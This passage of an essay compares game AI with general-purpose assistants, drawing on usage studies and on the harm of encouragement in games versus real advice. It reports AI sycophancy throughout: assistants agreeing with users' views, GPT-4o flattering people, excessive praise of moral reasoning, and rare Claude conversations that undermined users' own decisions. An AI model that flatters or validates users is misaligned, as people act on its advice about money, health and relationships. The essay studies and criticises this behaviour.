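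Records of conversations also show that role-play is a small part of what people do with general-purpose assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's global figures, in which about 37% of messages concerned work. By topic, 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health, and 28% concerned writing. Self-expression, a category that includes games, role-play, small talk and personal reflection, made up 7.5%. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the most common use outside work is seeking information or clarification.

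Advice on personal decisions is less common than practical guidance in general. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These made up about 6% of the roughly 639,000 conversations sampled. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of these requests.

Role-play is much more common on some other services. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from OpenRouter, which gives access to many models. According to the website Empirical Economics of AI, role-play made up 52% of the text handled by open-source models, which handled about 30% of the total. Role-play was therefore at least about 16% of all the text. The share of users who were role-playing may be different, because one long adventure can produce as much text as hundreds of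 short questions.

Self-expression and requests for help also overlap. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By the end of the period covered, roughly a fifth of conversations in each country were mainly expressive, meaning that users shared feelings, statements or reflections. But when one of the researchers read 400 of these expressive conversations, nearly all also contained a request for information, advice or help with a task. One user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether people in India would accept the age gap. A developer who treated that conversation only as self-expression would miss the user's question.

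### False victories and false answers

A false victory in a game usually has no consequences outside it. Someone who wins at *Warcraft* because the attackers stopped coming may overrate their own generalship, but they won't command a real army. People do, however, act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and later reported following its advice. They don't follow it blindly, though. In another experiment the paper cites, people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

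This weakens Johnson's rule that the player is always right. Users know whether an answer felt kind, but not always whether it was good advice. A Nigerian participant in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked ChatGPT what to do. If an assistant tells someone in that position that the seller is probably busy, they may feel relieved and rate the answer highly, then miss the chance to get their money back.

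Such ratings are even less useful because users usually give them before the main effects of the advice appear. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations found rare cases in which the AI undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and that those people initially rated the conversations positively. A developer could ask users again a month later, but many would have forgotten the conversation or wouldn't know whether different advice would have served them better.

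Many answers have no such consequences. For example, a bad film recommendation wastes two hours, about as much time as a disappointing evening playing a game.

### Flattery that nobody chose

Someone at *Warcraft*'s studio decided that the game's attackers should stop before they won, and a programmer wrote the rule. Dill says most game AI runs on simple algorithms that are easy to trace and debug. When Bungie's playtesters disliked the pause before enemies reacted, Bungie could remove it.

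An assistant can be sycophantic even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to flatter users. Naveed and Fain tested how often their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views about research on language technology. The version with no added instructions agreed 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the version told to be objective and 90% for the one told never to say users were wrong. Since the assistant could only agree or disagree with each claim, one that ignored the user's views should match them about half the time.

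Developers often have to guess why a model is sycophantic. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) calls sycophancy an apparently natural side effect of training on people's preferences, although other research has found that much of it is already present before that stage. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user didn't. It thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when a user objects and Claude has heard only one side.

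Anthropic couldn't fix this by deleting a rule, so it wrote practice scenarios based on the ways people push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and also improved on other subjects. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it can't tell how much the new training contributed.

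The lesson this weakens is Dill's advice to keep authorial control, because developers of assistants have much less of it to keep.

The contrast with games is only partial, because game AI can also have effects that nobody planned. Dill worked on the strategy game *Kohan 2*, whose computer opponent had secret access to the enemy's rough strength in each area and sometimes used hidden information to explore places where there was something good to find. Reviewers praised several clever behaviours that were side effects of these two cheats. Similarly, EA's matchmaking formula could pair weak players on a winning streak with strong opponents without anyone at EA deciding that it should.

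Developers are also responsible for more than they intend. OpenAI didn't intend to make GPT-4o flatter people, but it chose to reward thumbs-up ratings and release the update.

### Rules, endings and a known audience

A game's rules limit what can happen, and its genre and age rating tell people roughly what to expect. This makes a small playtest informative. Bungie could learn a lot about *Halo* from 30 people because they were all fighting the same aliens in the same places.

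Playtests are much less reassuring for an assistant than for a game, even if the testers answer honestly and accurately. If one person in 1,000 reacts badly to a product, a playtest with 30 people has only a 3% chance of including one of them. In a shooter, that person may have a frustrating evening. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so the same rate would mean more than a million people, some of whom might be asking about a medicine or a divorce.

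Some users are also in distress, and the developer may not know which. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize language models for well-being, discusses reports of people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. Relatives who read the conversations said the users took ordinary supportive phrases as evidence that the assistant agreed with them. The same phrases might have comforted someone just having a bad day. Some people told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so they may have nobody else to correct a mistake.

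Companies can't solve this by keeping emotional conversations in separate products. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a third said they had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

Most games also end or let the player start again, but an assistant with memory can carry a mistake forward. If it calls a weak plan promising on Monday and remembers the plan that way, it may base Friday's advice on the same judgement. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied 300 people. They recruited only people with at least 90 days of activity on ChatGPT, and the average was 714 days. Over the period studied, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's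 suggestions about where to go next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. ChatGPT was increasingly helping to choose the route during the conversation, whereas a game designer plans the player's route in advance.

Online games such as *World of Warcraft* can also go on for years, so assistants are not the only systems without an ending. But the designers of these games still know that a player's next activity will be one they built.

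### Play with real consequences

Most lessons from game AI apply almost unchanged to role-play with a chatbot, because the user has accepted a pretence. If the dragon in a fantasy adventure misses at a convenient moment, the chatbot hasn't misinformed the user. But a user can step out of the story and ask a factual question in the same conversation. Someone writing a crime story may ask whether a certain drug would really put a person to sleep, and the answer then has to be right. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that companion apps mix role-play with gamification and dark patterns. The lessons are even harder to apply to these apps, because users may take the relationship seriously.

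Some games have real consequences too, as when gamblers lose money. Huizinga defined play as free of material interest, which leaves gambling out. The sociologist Roger Caillois criticized him for this and proposed instead that play creates no wealth but can move it between players. Educational games are meant to affect what people do afterwards, and the rigged hiding game affected which adults preschoolers turned to for help.

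Other critics deny that play is sealed off from life at all. Edward Castronova, an economist who studied online worlds, argued in *Synthetic Worlds* (2005) that the boundary is porous because people carry attitudes and habits across it in both directions. *There Is No Magic Circle* (2009), by the game researcher Mia Consalvo, went further, arguing that the ordinary rules of life apply during a game alongside the game's own. The *FarmVille* players who planned their days around virtual harvests are evidence for both arguments.

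The Grasshopper, the main character of Suits's book, claims that everyone is playing elaborate games without knowing it, including carpenters who think they are just doing their job. If so, people asking for legal advice are players too. But this fits badly with Suits's own definition, which requires players to accept unnecessary obstacles voluntarily, because nobody can do that without knowing that the obstacles are unnecessary. The claim also wouldn't change the consequences of the carpenter's work, since a family would still get wet under a badly built roof.

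The critics are right that calling something a game doesn't make it harmless. It is more useful to ask what the person has agreed to and where the results end up.

| Case | Has the person accepted a pretence? | What can it affect? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warcraft*'s attack waves | In general, but not this trick | Mostly the game |
| A fantasy adventure with a chatbot | Yes | Mostly the story |
| A tournament with Papaya's hidden bots | No, players paid to face real people | The player's money |
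| A rigged learning game for small children | No | Whose help the child trusts later |
| A companion chatbot | Partly, and it varies by user | The user's feelings and relationships |
| A question about a medicine | No | The user's health |

By this test, Papaya's tournaments have more in common with the question about medicine than with *Warcraft*.

### A weak chess move and a weak business plan

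Suppose a beginner at chess brings out the queen on the second move, hoping for checkmate on the fourth. This is weak because an opponent who sees the threat can block it with a pawn that also attacks the queen, so the beginner has to waste a move retreating. A friendly chess program instead praises the beginner's attacking spirit, leaves the threat unblocked and loses.

The beginner has learned a bad habit, but it is easy to correct. The next careful opponent will block with the pawn, and the beginner will see within minutes what went wrong. They can then start a new game and try something else. If they doubt the program's praise, they can have a stronger chess program evaluate the move in seconds.

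Suppose a founder wants to leave a job and sell monthly boxes of snacks. Winning each customer costs $60 in advertising, and each brings in $10 a month after the cost of the snacks and postage. The founder assumes that customers will stay for a year, which would give a profit of $60 each, and plans to borrow $60,000 to win 1,000 of them. But customers get bored and leave after four months, so each brings in only $40, and the founder loses $20,000 as well as the salary from the old job.

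The founder shows the plan to an assistant, which calls it strong and offers to write the launch announcement. The chess program made its encouragement true by playing badly, but the assistant can't make customers stay. The founder will discover the mistake months later, after spending the money, and may blame the snacks or the advertisements instead of the assumption that customers would stay.

Assistants may also be more likely to overpraise a business plan than a chess move. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 42% of responses about moral reasoning, compared with 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions with known answers. For GPT-5.4, the rate on moral reasoning was 54%. The tests didn't include chess or business plans, but a chess move is closer to a question with a known answer, while a business plan depends more on judgement.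 Most of the praise was for the user's conclusions rather than their intelligence or effort, so users could easily mistake it for an assessment.

Encouragement is risky here mainly because of the loan, not because the subject is business rather than chess. The same praise would do little harm if the founder had written the plan for a business game at an evening class, and the chess program's praise would become much more dangerous if the player began betting the rent on matches.

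The beginner and the founder could both still use encouragement. The chess program could praise the idea of attacking, show what happens when the pawn comes forward, and let the beginner take the move back. The assistant could praise whatever is good in the plan, explain that the profit depends on how long customers stay, and suggest trying it on 50 customers before leaving the job. The advertising would cost $3,000. If those customers left after four months, the founder would lose $1,000 and could try again, much as the chess player can.
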